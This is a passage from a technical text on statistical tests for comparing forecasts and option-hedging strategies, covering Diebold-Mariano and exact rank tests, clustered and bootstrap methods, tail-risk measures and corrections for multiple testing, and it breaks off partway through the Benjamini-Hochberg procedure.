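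The split removes only the correlation due to overlap. If the differentials follow an autoregression with ρ = 0.5, values three months apart still have a correlation of 0.125. The test on each subsample then rejects a true null hypothesis about 3.5% of the time at the 1.67% threshold, so the overall false positive rate can be as high as about 10%.

Luger's tests of exchangeable forecast errors use the same subsamples but can avoid dividing the threshold. His procedure calculates the absolute value of the sum of the differentials in each subsample, and the test statistic is the largest of these *h* values. It then flips the signs of the differentials at random, say 99 times, and calculates the same maximum each time. If the real maximum is among the five largest of the 100, the test rejects at the 5% level. For one-step forecasts, this Monte Carlo method controls the false positive rate exactly,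 even with few random draws. For longer horizons, the random flips treat neighbouring months in different subsamples as independent, which they aren't, so it is less clear that the control is exact. In Luger's simulations, the test still had its stated false positive rate, and its power was close to that of the Diebold-Mariano test after he adjusted the latter's critical values to give it the same false positive rate.

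He also applied the tests to monthly Treasury bill rates from 1993 to 2003, comparing two forecasts of the three-month rate three months ahead. One forecast imposed the expectations theory, which holds that the six-month rate is the average of the current and the expected three-month rate, apart from a risk premium. The other estimated the relationship without that restriction. Fitting the models on 60 months at a time left 60 differentials, which formed the three subsamples of 20 described above. No test rejected equal accuracy for the United States, but some did for Canada, where the theory did worse the longer the estimation window was.

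### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test keeps the whole record and instead estimates how much the correlation adds to the variance. Let *d*<sub>t</sub> be the loss differential at time *t*, *d̄* its mean over *n* forecasts, and

γ̂<sub>k</sub> = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*d*<sub>t</sub> − *d̄*)(*d*<sub>t−k</sub> − *d̄*) over *t* = *k* + 1, …, *n*.

This is the estimated autocovariance at lag *k*, and γ̂<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary variance. The long-run variance is

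ω̂² = γ̂<sub>0</sub> + 2(γ̂<sub>1</sub> + γ̂<sub>2</sub> + … + γ̂<sub>h−1</sub>),

and the test statistic is

DM = *d̄* / √(ω̂²/*n*).

The sum stops at lag *h* − 1 because the errors of optimal forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that lag. In large samples, the statistic has a standard normal distribution if the expected differential is zero, so the analyst rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

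The assumptions concern only the differentials, which don't need to be symmetrically distributed. They must have a constant mean, a finite variance and autocovariances that depend only on the distance between two dates, and their correlation must fade quickly enough as that distance grows. The procedure amounts to regressing the differential on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. An analyst can add other variables to the regression, such as a recession indicator, to see whether the better model depends on the state of the economy.

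Harvey, Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a small-sample correction in 1997. It multiplies DM by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*]

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For *h* = 1, the corrected test is exactly the paired t-test.

Forecasts two months ahead might give the eight differentials 3, 4, 2, −1, −2, 1, 4 and 5. Their mean is 2, and their deviations from it are 1, 2, 0, −3, −4, −1, 2 and 3. The squared deviations add up to 44, so γ̂<sub>0</sub> = 44/8 = 5.5. The products of neighbouring deviations are 2, 0, 0, 12, 4, −2 and 6, which add up to 22, so γ̂<sub>1</sub> = 22/8 = 2.75. The long-run variance is therefore 5.5 + 2 × 2.75 = 11, twice the ordinary variance. The correction factor is √(5.25/8) = 0.81.

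| Calculation | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DM without the lag, normal distribution | 2.41 | 0.016 |
| Paired t-test | 2.26 | 0.059 |
| DM with one lag, normal distribution | 1.71 | 0.088 |
| DM with one lag and the small-sample correction | 1.38 | 0.21 |

The signed-rank test, which ignores the correlation, gives 0.086 for these data when it uses midranks for the ties.

In their 1995 simulations, Diebold and Mariano found that their mean-based test rejected a true null hypothesis too often in small samples, by an amount that depended on the serial correlation. The same paper proposed the sign test and the signed-rank test as alternatives. Neither relies on a large-sample approximation, so if their assumptions hold within each subsample, the split versions reject a true null no more often than the nominal rate at any sample size. The mean-based test has no such guarantee, and when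 Luger simulated records of 8 to 64 forecasts with squared losses, it rejected more than 20% of the time in some two-step cases at a nominal 5%. The 1997 correction reduced the excess without eliminating it. Luger notes that the t distribution is strictly justified only for independent, normally distributed differentials, which need no lags.

After allowing for correlation, an analyst often can't tell from a short record whether two models differ in accuracy. Ashley estimates that a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant at the 5% level.

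### Fragile estimates of the long-run variance

The weak point of the Diebold-Mariano test is ω̂², which adds up several noisy autocovariances. It can be negative, and then the statistic is undefined. Suppose six differentials from two-step forecasts alternate between 3 and −1. Their mean is 1, γ̂<sub>0</sub> is 4 and γ̂<sub>1</sub> is −3.33, so ω̂² = γ̂<sub>0</sub> + 2γ̂<sub>1</sub> = 4 − 6.67 = −2.67.

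Diebold and Mariano thought negative variance estimates would be rare, but they had simulated forecasts only up to two steps ahead. Harvey and colleagues simulated longer horizons and found that, for forecasts six steps ahead, the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with 8. Several published studies have compared forecasts six or more steps ahead using fewer than 25 observations.

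Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the two-sided test rejects automatically. With 16 forecasts six steps ahead, these automatic rejections alone would produce a false positive rate of about 20%. Never rejecting in these cases avoids those false positives but reduces power. Analysts can instead fall back on γ̂<sub>0</sub>, which ignores the correlation, or use an estimator that can't be negative. One such estimator uses the Bartlett kernel, which gives autocovariances weights that decline steadily to zero as the lag grows.

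Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, proposed tests whose critical values allow for the noise in the variance estimate. Harvey and colleagues found that one of these tests, which estimates the long-run variance from the slowest cycles in the differentials, performed best for forecasts several steps ahead.

The usual theory treats the estimated variance as if it were the true one, which is reasonable only when the number of lags is small relative to the record. Fixed-smoothing methods, the family to which Coroneo and Iacone's tests belong, use more lags and larger critical values. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for R, show how much this can matter. They compare forecasts of current-quarter US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a forecast of no change, using squared errors over the 40 quarters from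 2007 to 2016:

| Method | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
| With the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Bartlett kernel, few lags, normal distribution | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Bartlett kernel, more lags, fixed smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Cosine-based variance, fixed smoothing | 1.83 | 2.78 | no |
| Coroneo and Iacone's estimator | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |
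| t-test on the means of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | no |

The third and fourth methods have almost the same statistic but opposite results, because the fourth has a much larger critical value. When Shin and Schor varied the number of lags in the fourth method, it rejected only at the three smallest settings. They recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the two groups disagree, since their simulations show that the standard tests reject far too often in short samples. A failure to reject doesn't show that the professional forecasters were no better than a forecast of no change, because all seven statistics have the same sign and 40 quarters are too few for the more cautious fixed-smoothing tests.

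The last method, by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller, needs no estimate of the long-run variance. It divides the differentials into consecutive blocks, averages each block and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages, which are nearly independent if the blocks are long enough. For the eight differentials above, four blocks of two have means of 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 4.5, which gives a *t* of 1.68 and a p-value of 0.19.

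An analyst could also run the signed-rank test on the block means. If the differentials have a finite variance, averages over long blocks are close to normal, and therefore close to symmetric. Using block means would reduce the problem of skewed differentials as well as the correlation, but the test cannot reject at the 5% level with fewer than six blocks.

### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

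Diebold objects that the Diebold-Mariano test "was not intended for comparing models", although many researchers use it to compare models that they have fitted themselves. The test takes the forecasts as given, and many forecasts come from surveys, market prices or proprietary systems that the analyst can't inspect. For choosing between models, he recommends methods that use the whole sample, because setting aside data to compare forecasts wastes information. One such method is to choose the model with the lowest Schwarz criterion, *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of estimated parameters, *n* is here the size of the full sample and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model.

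This is good advice for someone who can write down the likelihoods of both models. A buyer choosing between two vendors' forecasts can't do that, and needs to know which forecasts will have the smaller errors.

Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, describe a family of tests for each of these two purposes. The first family, which includes the original Diebold-Mariano test, evaluates the entire forecasting method, including how the forecaster estimates the parameters and from how much data. The second, which began with work by Kenneth West, tests whether the models would be equally accurate with their parameters at the true values, and corrects for the noise in the estimates.

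A small example shows that the two null hypotheses can differ. Suppose a series consists of independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A always forecasts 0, and model B forecasts the average of the last 20 observations. B would also forecast 0 if it used the true mean, so the models are equally accurate in West's sense. But the average of 20 observations has a variance of 1/20, so B's expected squared error is 1.05 and A's is 1. A's forecasts are therefore better, and the difference will be visible in a long enough record.

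These models are nested, meaning the smaller is a special case of the larger. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, show that the larger model is expected to have the higher squared error in the sample even when its extra parameters would neither help nor hurt the forecasts at their true values. They propose a test that adjusts for this. In the example, the adjustment would be the average squared gap between the two forecasts, 0.05. Without it, a researcher testing whether the larger model has any predictive content will too often conclude that it has none.

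If the estimation sample keeps growing, B's forecasts approach A's. *Novel approach to predictive accuracy testing in nested environments* explains that the squared-loss differentials and their variance then shrink to zero, so the normal approximation to the Diebold-Mariano statistic fails. Estimating the parameters on a rolling window of fixed length avoids this, because the noise in B's forecasts never disappears. Luger used rolling windows for his Treasury bill models, which are nested. His exact tests remain valid tests of exchangeability under any estimation scheme, but they don't test West's hypothesis. In the example, A's and B's errors aren't exchangeable, because A's have a variance of 1 and B's have a variance of 1.05.

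Even the null hypothesis about forecasts made with estimated parameters can be hard to satisfy. A stricter version requires the forecasts to have equal expected losses given everything known when they are made, including the current parameter estimates. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs an example where this holds, to show how unlikely it is in practice. In his simulations, the test of this hypothesis can have the right false positive rate but typically has low power.

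Correcting for estimation noise normally requires knowing the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation sample, which outside forecasters seldom disclose. Demetrescu and colleagues do without this information by averaging the loss differentials over short rolling windows and using the largest average as the test statistic. Estimation noise has a negligible effect on each average if the window is a small enough part of the record. The critical values come from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values.

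This test can also detect differences that cancel out over the full record, such as when A is better in the first half and B in the second. It showed that forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters beat simple statistical ones mainly during recessions and were about as accurate in calmer periods.

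## Comparing hedging errors

An analyst can score a forecast using only the forecast and the outcome, but has to calculate a hedging error from option prices, the price of the underlying asset and the position the model recommended.

### From option prices to a hedging error

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset, the underlying, at a fixed price (the strike) on a later date. Suppose a dealer sells a call for *C*<sub>0</sub> and wants protection against price changes until tomorrow. The dealer buys δ units of the underlying at *S*<sub>0</sub> each and lends or borrows the remaining cash, *C*<sub>0</sub> − δ*S*<sub>0</sub>, at the overnight rate *r*. Tomorrow the underlying costs *S*<sub>1</sub> and the option costs *C*<sub>1</sub>. Closing both positions leaves the dealer with

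*e* = δ*S*<sub>1</sub> + (1 + *r*)(*C*<sub>0</sub> − δ*S*<sub>0</sub>) − *C*<sub>1</sub>.

When the interest rate *r* is negligible, the one-period hedging error equals the gain on the underlying, δ(*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>), minus the rise in the option's price, *C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>0</sub>. For example, with δ = 0.5, if the underlying rises from 100 to 102 and the option rises from 5.00 to 6.10, the error is 1.00 − 1.10 = −0.10.

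Different models give different values of δ, the hedge ratio. The usual benchmark is the Black-Scholes delta, the rate at which the option's price changes with the underlying's price under the Black-Scholes formula. Ruf and Wang (2020), in *Hedging with Neural Networks*, instead train a neural network to choose the δ that minimises the mean squared hedging error, the average of *e*² over all options and days. Under some simplifying assumptions, a dealer in a competitive market charges customers a premium proportional to this average.

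Ruf and Wang divide each error by the price of the underlying so that errors from different years are comparable. Dividing by the option's price would give too much weight to options that are far out of the money, which pay nothing unless the underlying moves a long way. As with the percentage errors discussed earlier, the choice of divisor can change the ranks in a signed-rank test.

A model that prices options accurately may not hedge them well, because δ depends on how the model's price changes with the underlying, not on the price itself. In *HARP-Net*, Bhambu, Baliarsingh and colleagues (2026) therefore train a pricing network directly on its squared hedging profit and loss. They follow each hedge until the option expires, so the hedging error is the sum of many one-period errors.

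### Earning more and hedging better

If two models hedge the same option, the option's price cancels when the analyst subtracts one signed error from the other:

*e*<sub>B</sub> − *e*<sub>A</sub> = (δ<sub>B</sub> − δ<sub>A</sub>)(*S*<sub>1</sub> − (1 + *r*)*S*<sub>0</sub>).

The result is the difference between the two positions in the underlying, multiplied by the underlying's gain over the overnight rate. A signed-rank test on these results therefore shows which model earned more. In a rising market, that is the model that held more of the underlying. The raw forecast errors in the first section had a similar flaw.

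In the following made-up record, model A always holds 0.5 units of the underlying and model B always holds 0.7. The underlying rises every day, and the interest rate is zero.

| Day | Change in underlying | Change in option | Error A | Error B | Error B − error A | Absolute-loss differential (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
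| 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Model B's hedge earned 2.7 in total and model A's earned 0.1. B's earned more on all six days, so a signed-rank test on the signed errors gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, in B's favour. The same test on the absolute errors also gives 0.031, but in A's favour. B's profit came from holding too much of an asset that happened to rise, and B's hedge would have lost money if the asset had fallen.

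### When variance and mean square differ

Many studies of hedging measure risk by the variance of the hedged position. Variance measures errors from their own average instead of from zero, so a hedge that lost exactly 5 every day would have a variance of zero. The mean squared error also includes the square of the mean error, so the two measures agree only when that mean is zero. In the table, B's errors have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.039, but their mean square is 0.242, so the variance understates them by a factor of about six.

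*Hedging under square loss* (Bloznelis, 2018) argues that variance is a valid risk measure only when the expected error is zero. It compares using variance to drawing the bullseye around the shots after firing them. A dealer who knew in advance about a steady loss of 5 could add it to the option's price, and the variance would then describe the remaining risk. But the expected value of a financial price is seldom known.

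Over one day, the difference between the mean square and the variance of the hedging error rarely matters. If the underlying returns 8% a year more than the overnight rate and has a daily standard deviation of 1%, its mean daily excess return is about 0.03%, and the square of that mean is about a thousandth of the variance. Over a year, the ratio is about a quarter. Ruf and Wang use the mean square in place of the variance for a one-period hedge, and note that if the underlying earns the risk-free rate on average, the mean error doesn't depend on the hedge ratio δ.

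### Frequent wins with a larger average error

Studies of hedging often report a win rate, the share of options on which a method has a smaller absolute error than a benchmark. Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Tradable Itô Signatures*, report both win rates and mean errors, and the two measures give opposite rankings in some of their results. Their method fits a combination of simple trading strategies to past price paths, giving more weight to paths that resemble the current one. One variant, WlsSig, uses ordinary weighted regression. Their preferred variant, WlassoSig, adds a penalty that drops weak terms.

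They tested these variants on traded S&P 500 options, with the Black-Scholes delta as the benchmark, and on synthetic options whose payoff depends on the index's whole path. An Asian call pays according to the average price and a lookback call according to the highest price. For these, the benchmark is a hedge calculated by simulation. The errors below are mean absolute errors at expiry, scaled by price and multiplied by 1,000:

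| Options | Variant | Win rate | Variant's mean error | Benchmark's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian calls, 5 days to expiry | WlsSig | 77.4% | 12.73 | 4.819 |
| Asian calls, 5 days to expiry | WlassoSig | 70.3% | 4.917 | 4.819 |
| Lookback calls, 5 days to expiry | WlsSig | 64.3% | 82.42 | 7.435 |
| S&P 500 calls, 50–100 days to expiry | WlassoSig | 73.8% | 12.0 | 7.815 |
| S&P 500 calls, over 100 days to expiry | WlassoSig | 63.0% | 18.91 | 9.595 |

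These rows are exceptions. WlassoSig has a lower mean error than the benchmark over all S&P 500 options (5.445 against 6.007) and for every type of synthetic option.

In the first row, WlsSig has a smaller error than the benchmark on more than three-quarters of the options, but its mean error is 2.6 times as large because its occasional failures are severe. The means differ by 7.91, and WlsSig has the larger error on 22.6% of the options. On those options, its error must therefore exceed the benchmark's by at least 7.91/0.226 = 35 on average, which is seven times the benchmark's mean error.

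The 77.4% win rate alone proves that a signed-rank test on the 21,084 options in this row would favour WlsSig. W+ is smallest when the wins take all the lowest ranks, and even then it would be about 0.774² = 60% of the total of all ranks, compared with the 50% expected under the null hypothesis. Treating the options as independent, this gives a z-score of at least 25. In a large sample, any method that wins more than 70.7% of the time has a W+ above its null mean, however badly it does on the rest, because 0.707² is one half.

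Win rates also depend on which options the analyst includes. Guo and colleagues hedge Asian calls at seven strikes, and WlassoSig's overall win rate is 71.8%. At the three strikes furthest above the index, it wins between 97% and 100% of the time. These options seldom pay anything, and the benchmark's errors on them are already small. At the other four strikes, its win rates are 48.0%, 50.5%, 54.1% and 52.7%, and its mean error is slightly higher than the benchmark's at each. Adding more strikes far above the index would raise the overall win rate without changing the method.

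### Options that share one price move

A study may hedge hundreds of options on a single day, but all of them face the same move in the underlying. The squared-loss differential for each option is

*e*<sub>B</sub>² − *e*<sub>A</sub>² = (δ<sub>B</sub> − δ<sub>A</sub>)(*S*<sub>1</sub> − (1 + *r*)*S*<sub>0</sub>)(*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub>),

and the middle factor is the same for every option that day. If a model's hedge ratios are too high for one call, they are probably too high for the call at the next strike as well, so the differentials tend to have the same sign.

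If any two differentials from the same day have correlation ρ and different days are independent, then with *m* options a day the variance of the overall average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For 100 options a day and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 30.7. A record of 100 days then has 10,000 rows, but their average has the same variance as an average of about 10,000/30.7 = 326 independent differentials.

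Adding more options per day adds little information. With 1,000 options a day, the 100,000 rows would carry as much information as 333 independent ones, and the limit for any number of options is 100/0.3, or about 333. Another 100 days would double the information.

If the signed ranks have the same correlation, the standard deviation of W+ is √30.7 ≈ 5.5 times the value the usual formula gives. A signed-rank test at the 5% level on the 10,000 rows would then reject a true null hypothesis about 72% of the time.

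Hedges that last several days also overlap in time. Guo and colleagues start seven synthetic options on each trading day, so the 21,084 rows for five-day Asian calls come from 3,012 starting days, which contain about 600 non-overlapping five-day periods. For options with 100 days to expiry, the 20,419 rows cover only about 29 non-overlapping periods. The z-score of 25 calculated above is therefore far too large. With 600 independent observations it would be about 4.

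### Signed-rank tests for clustered data

The simplest remedy is to average the loss differentials within each day and test the daily averages, as with the block means in the previous section. This leaves 100 numbers instead of 10,000.

Statisticians have also adapted the signed-rank test itself to data that come in clusters. Bernard Rosner, Robert Glynn and Mei-Ling Ting Lee published one version in 2006. It ranks all the differentials together, as usual, but flips the signs of whole clusters instead of single observations. Take six days with two options each, and suppose that the twelve signed ranks are:

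| Day | Signed ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −3, −4 | −7 |
| 3 | 5, 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 9, 10 | 19 |
| 6 | 11, 12 | 23 |

The ordinary test has a W− of 7. Of the 4,096 sign patterns for twelve options, 19 have a W− of 7 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 38/4,096, or 0.009. Flipping the signs of whole days gives only 64 patterns. In three of them, the negative days have sums that total 7 or less: no negative days, day 1 alone, or day 2 alone. The p-value is therefore 6/64, or 0.094, and the result is no longer significant. If the differentials are the whole numbers from 1 to 12, with the signs shown, a signed-rank test on the six daily averages also gives a p-value of 0.094.

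Somnath Datta and Glen Satten proposed another version in 2008 for cases where cluster size is related to the outcome. Their test in effect draws one observation at random from each cluster, calculates the signed-rank statistic and averages it over all possible draws, so that every cluster counts equally. Option data can need this because an exchange may list many more strikes after a large price move, and a test that pools all the options would then give turbulent days more weight. The number of listed options also grows over time. In one study, an average of 169 S&P 500 contracts a day passed the filters in 1996–2004, and 5,458 in 2014–2025.

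The block bootstrap keeps the correlation without using ranks. The analyst draws whole days at random with replacement until the new sample has as many days as the original, calculates the difference between the two models' averages, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of these differences estimates the uncertainty in the difference calculated from the original sample. If hedges overlap in time, the blocks have to be runs of consecutive days longer than the overlap.

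All of these methods need enough days. A signed-rank test on daily averages, for example, needs at least six, no matter how many options each day contains.

### A Bitcoin study with 16 test days

*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) compares six ways of hedging Bitcoin options sold by a dealer who rebalances hourly for up to a day. The test set has 11,546 hedged options, but they come from only 16 days, the first of each month from September 2023 to December 2024. Kumar therefore uses a block bootstrap over whole days, with 5,000 resamples.

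One of the six strategies, the Whalley-Wilmott band, trades only when the position drifts too far from the Black-Scholes delta. It makes about 2.5 trades per option, against about 20 for the others. Three others are neural networks. The table compares the band, the Black-Scholes delta and one of the networks, with differences in dollars per option:

| Comparison | Measure | Mean difference | 95% interval | p-value |
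|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band minus Black-Scholes delta | Profit and loss | +8.66 | −3.36 to 20.74 | 0.164 |
| Band minus Black-Scholes delta | Trading cost | −1.79 | −2.21 to −1.39 | < 0.0001 |
| Network minus band | Profit and loss | −17.08 | −30.39 to −4.91 | 0.0044 |
| Network minus Black-Scholes delta | Profit and loss | −8.42 | −17.21 to 0.02 | 0.051 |

The cost saving is statistically significant because trading less often is cheaper on almost every day. The difference in profit is larger but varies much more from day to day, and 16 days are too few to distinguish it from chance.

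Even a significant difference in profit would not show that the band hedges better, because these are signed profits. The option's gain or loss is the same under both strategies, so the 8.66 difference consists of 1.79 saved in costs and 6.87 from holding different amounts of Bitcoin while its price moved. The test period included a strong rally. In a calmer period from January to August 2023, the band's average profit was slightly lower than the Black-Scholes delta's, although it still saved on costs.

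The bootstrap also has weaknesses with so few days. For 16 equally sized days with normally distributed averages, the interval should be about 12% wider than the bootstrap interval. This would not change which of the four results are significant at 5%. The 5,000 resamples cannot support a p-value below 0.0001, because the smallest non-zero two-sided value they can give is 0.0004. If the band was cheaper on each of the 16 days, a signed-rank test on the daily averages would give an exact p-value of 2/65,536, or 0.00003.

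### Daily averages in a Diebold-Mariano test

With thousands of days, the daily averages are enough for a Diebold-Mariano test. *Joint Calibration of the Volatility Surface and Variance Term Structure* (Yoo, 2026) compares two ways of fitting an option pricing model with varying volatility and jumps in the underlying price. The unrestricted version refits all eight parameters every day, while the restricted version fixes the jump sizes and takes the current variance from high-frequency returns. The unrestricted version fits option prices more closely, with an average error of 0.61 volatility points, compared with 1.11 for the restricted version.

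Each version hedges up to 15 S&P 500 options a day from 1996 to 2025, which gives 88,391 hedged options on 7,445 days. Yoo averages the squared errors within each day and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the daily differences, with a variance estimate that includes ten lags. The table shows the results for hedges that minimise the variance implied by the fitted model. The errors are root mean squares in hundredths of a percent of the index, and a positive statistic favours the restricted version:

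| Hedge uses | Restricted | Unrestricted | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 15.1 | 13.1 | −10.59 |
| Index and one option | 9.0 | 9.4 | 3.86 |
| Index and two options | 11.4 | 15.3 | 2.30 |

The version with the better fit hedges better with the index alone but worse once the hedge includes options.

The last two rows also show that a large difference can be weaker evidence than a small one. In squared terms, the gap with two options is about 14 times the gap with one, but its statistic is smaller, so its standard error must be more than twenty times as large. The daily differences evidently include very large losses on some days, and a signed-rank test would limit the influence of those days.

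Yoo separately examines 24 days with a detected jump in the index. With two options, the restricted hedges removed 94.9% of the squared error of an unhedged position on those days and the unrestricted hedges removed 91.5%, but the *t*-statistic for the difference was only 1.13. Hedges held for a week start on Wednesdays, so their holding periods avoid the overlap described above.

### Fourteen windows of S&P 500 options

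Ruf and Wang divide their S&P 500 data into 14 overlapping windows. In each window, they fit the models on 900 days and test them on the next 180. The test periods don't overlap, so no option price is scored twice, but neighbouring windows share most of their training data.

Ruf and Wang's network has a much lower mean squared hedging error than the Black-Scholes delta, but simple linear regressions do about as well, reducing the error by roughly 15–20%. Even multiplying the delta by 0.9 for calls and 1.1 for puts (options to sell) works very well. The adjustment helps because volatility tends to fall when the index rises, which reduces the call's gain and increases the put's loss. They judge the differences between their best regressions to be neither statistically nor economically significant.

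An analyst could also handle clustering by calculating each model's mean squared error in each window and running a signed-rank test on the 14 pairs. At the 5% level, the test rejects if the smaller rank sum is 21 or less. Two of the test periods were much more turbulent than the rest, one during the sell-off of 2015–16 and the other in early 2018, when the index fell by about 10%. If a model won the other 12 windows but lost these two by the largest margins, the losses would take ranks 13 and 14, which sum to 27, and the result would not be significant.

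Ruf and Wang also show that a faulty split between training and test data makes the neural network's advantage look much larger than it is. One such mistake is to assign options to the two sets at random. Options from the same day then appear in both, so the analyst tests the network on price moves that were in its training data. Clustering the significance test by day doesn't remove this bias.

### Simulated price paths

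Many hedging studies avoid the shortage of data by simulating prices. *Deep Hedging*, the 2018 paper that named the practice of training neural networks to hedge, tested its networks on simulated paths of 30 trading days with randomly changing volatility. According to Kumar, such studies often use between 100,000 and a million paths.

The paths are independent, so a signed-rank test on them has no clustering problem if each path has one option. But with so many paths, almost any difference is significant. If two hedges' average losses differ by 0.01 standard deviations of the loss differentials, a paired t-test on 100,000 paths has an expected z-score of 0.01 × √100,000 ≈ 3.2. With a million paths, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations is enough for significance at 5%. The size of the difference is then more informative than the p-value.

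The p-value also does not account for variation from training. Retraining a network from different random starting values produces a slightly different hedge. Suppose its average loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, in the same units. The difference in average loss between two networks of the same design then has a standard deviation of 0.042, while the sampling error with 100,000 paths is only 0.003. A 5% test would find a significant difference between two such networks about 88% of the time.

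Such a result would be correct for a bank choosing between those two trained networks, because one of them is better on simulated paths. It would not show which design is better. To find that out, the researcher needs to train each design several times and treat each run's average loss as one observation. Guo and colleagues repeat their simulated experiments ten times and report intervals across the repetitions. If both designs train on the same simulated data in each repetition, the runs are paired, and a signed-rank test on the ten pairs can give a p-value as low as 0.002.

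Simulating more paths also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how real prices behave. Kumar notes that published comparisons often simulate prices from the kind of process the models assume, but has only 16 days of real data for testing.

### Tail-risk measures

Squared errors penalize unexpected profits as well as losses, but a dealer may care only about large losses. Expected shortfall, also known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), measures these directly. At the 95% level, it is the average of the worst 5% of losses. It is defined for a set of outcomes rather than a single path, so there are no path-by-path pairs for a signed-rank test to rank.

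Suppose two models hedge the same 100 paths. Model A loses 20 on paths 1 to 5 and 1 on every other path. Model B loses 10 on paths 6 to 10 and 2 on every other path. The five worst losses are on different paths for the two models, and their mean, the expected shortfall, is 20 for A and 10 for B. A signed-rank test on the losses still strongly favours A (z = 7.7) because A has the smaller loss on 95 of the 100 paths.

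Mathematically, expected shortfall can be rewritten as an average over paths. If *c* is the threshold at which a model's worst 5% of losses begin, its expected shortfall is the mean of

*c* + max(*L* − *c*, 0)/0.05,

where *L* is the loss on a path. With thresholds of 1 for A and 2 for B, this quantity is 381 on A's five worst paths and 1 on its others, which average 20. For B it is 162 and 2, which average 10. A signed-rank test on these numbers still favours A with the same z-score, because the ranks don't change. A paired t-test does compare the two averages, but its statistic is only about 1.1 in B's favour, since the result depends on ten paths.

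The block bootstrap works for expected shortfall without this rewriting. In each resample of days, the analyst recalculates both models' expected shortfalls and subtracts one from the other. Kumar reports an expected shortfall (CVaR) of −864 dollars for the Whalley-Wilmott band and −885 for the Black-Scholes delta, but the published tests cover only mean profit and cost. The worst 5% of the 11,546 options is 578 options. Since options on the same day share one price path, most of those 578 may come from a few of the 16 days, so the uncertainty about the 21-dollar difference could be large.

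The analyst can also use a label-swapping test, exchanging the two models' results for whole days at a time and recalculating the difference in expected shortfall for each arrangement. With 16 days, there are 65,536 arrangements. The p-value is exact if the days are independent and the two models' losses are exchangeable within each day, so a rejection could also come from a difference between the loss distributions other than in expected shortfall.

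## Correcting for many pairwise tests

Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 tests. If all ten are equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level produces 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>45</sup>, or about 90%.

The 45 pairwise tests are not independent, because each model takes part in nine of them. A model that had a lucky year looks better than several rivals, so false positives come in groups. The average number of false positives per tournament is still 2.25, but more tournaments have none. Suppose that the ten models' losses have equal variances and equal correlations with one another, and that the analyst runs paired t-tests on a long record. Two tests that share a model then have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the direction of subtraction, and the chance of at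 least one false positive is about 63%.

### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

A family is the set of tests across which the analyst wants to control false positives. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, which is 63% in the example above. The lecture notes *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) distinguish weak control of this rate, which holds only when every null hypothesis is true, from strong control, which holds however many are false. A tournament needs strong control because it usually includes a few models that are plainly worse than the others.

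The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, and the share counts as zero when the procedure rejects nothing. If an analyst rejects 20 hypotheses and one of them is true, the share is 5%. When all the null hypotheses are true, every rejection is false, so the share is either 0 or 1 and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise it is at most the family-wise rate.

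A bank about to replace its hedging model based on one comparison would want to control the family-wise error rate. Controlling the false discovery rate is better for drawing up a shortlist of models for further testing, because a few false entries are tolerable at that stage.

### Three corrections on six p-values

Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests. Suppose their p-values are 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.30. Without a correction, the analyst rejects five null hypotheses at the 5% level.

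The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only the p-value of 0.001 is below it. The overall chance of a false positive can't exceed the sum of the six separate chances, which is 5%. The same reasoning applies to Diebold and Mariano's split of the record.

Holm's method starts in the same way but relaxes the threshold after each rejection:

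1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the hypotheses before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/6.
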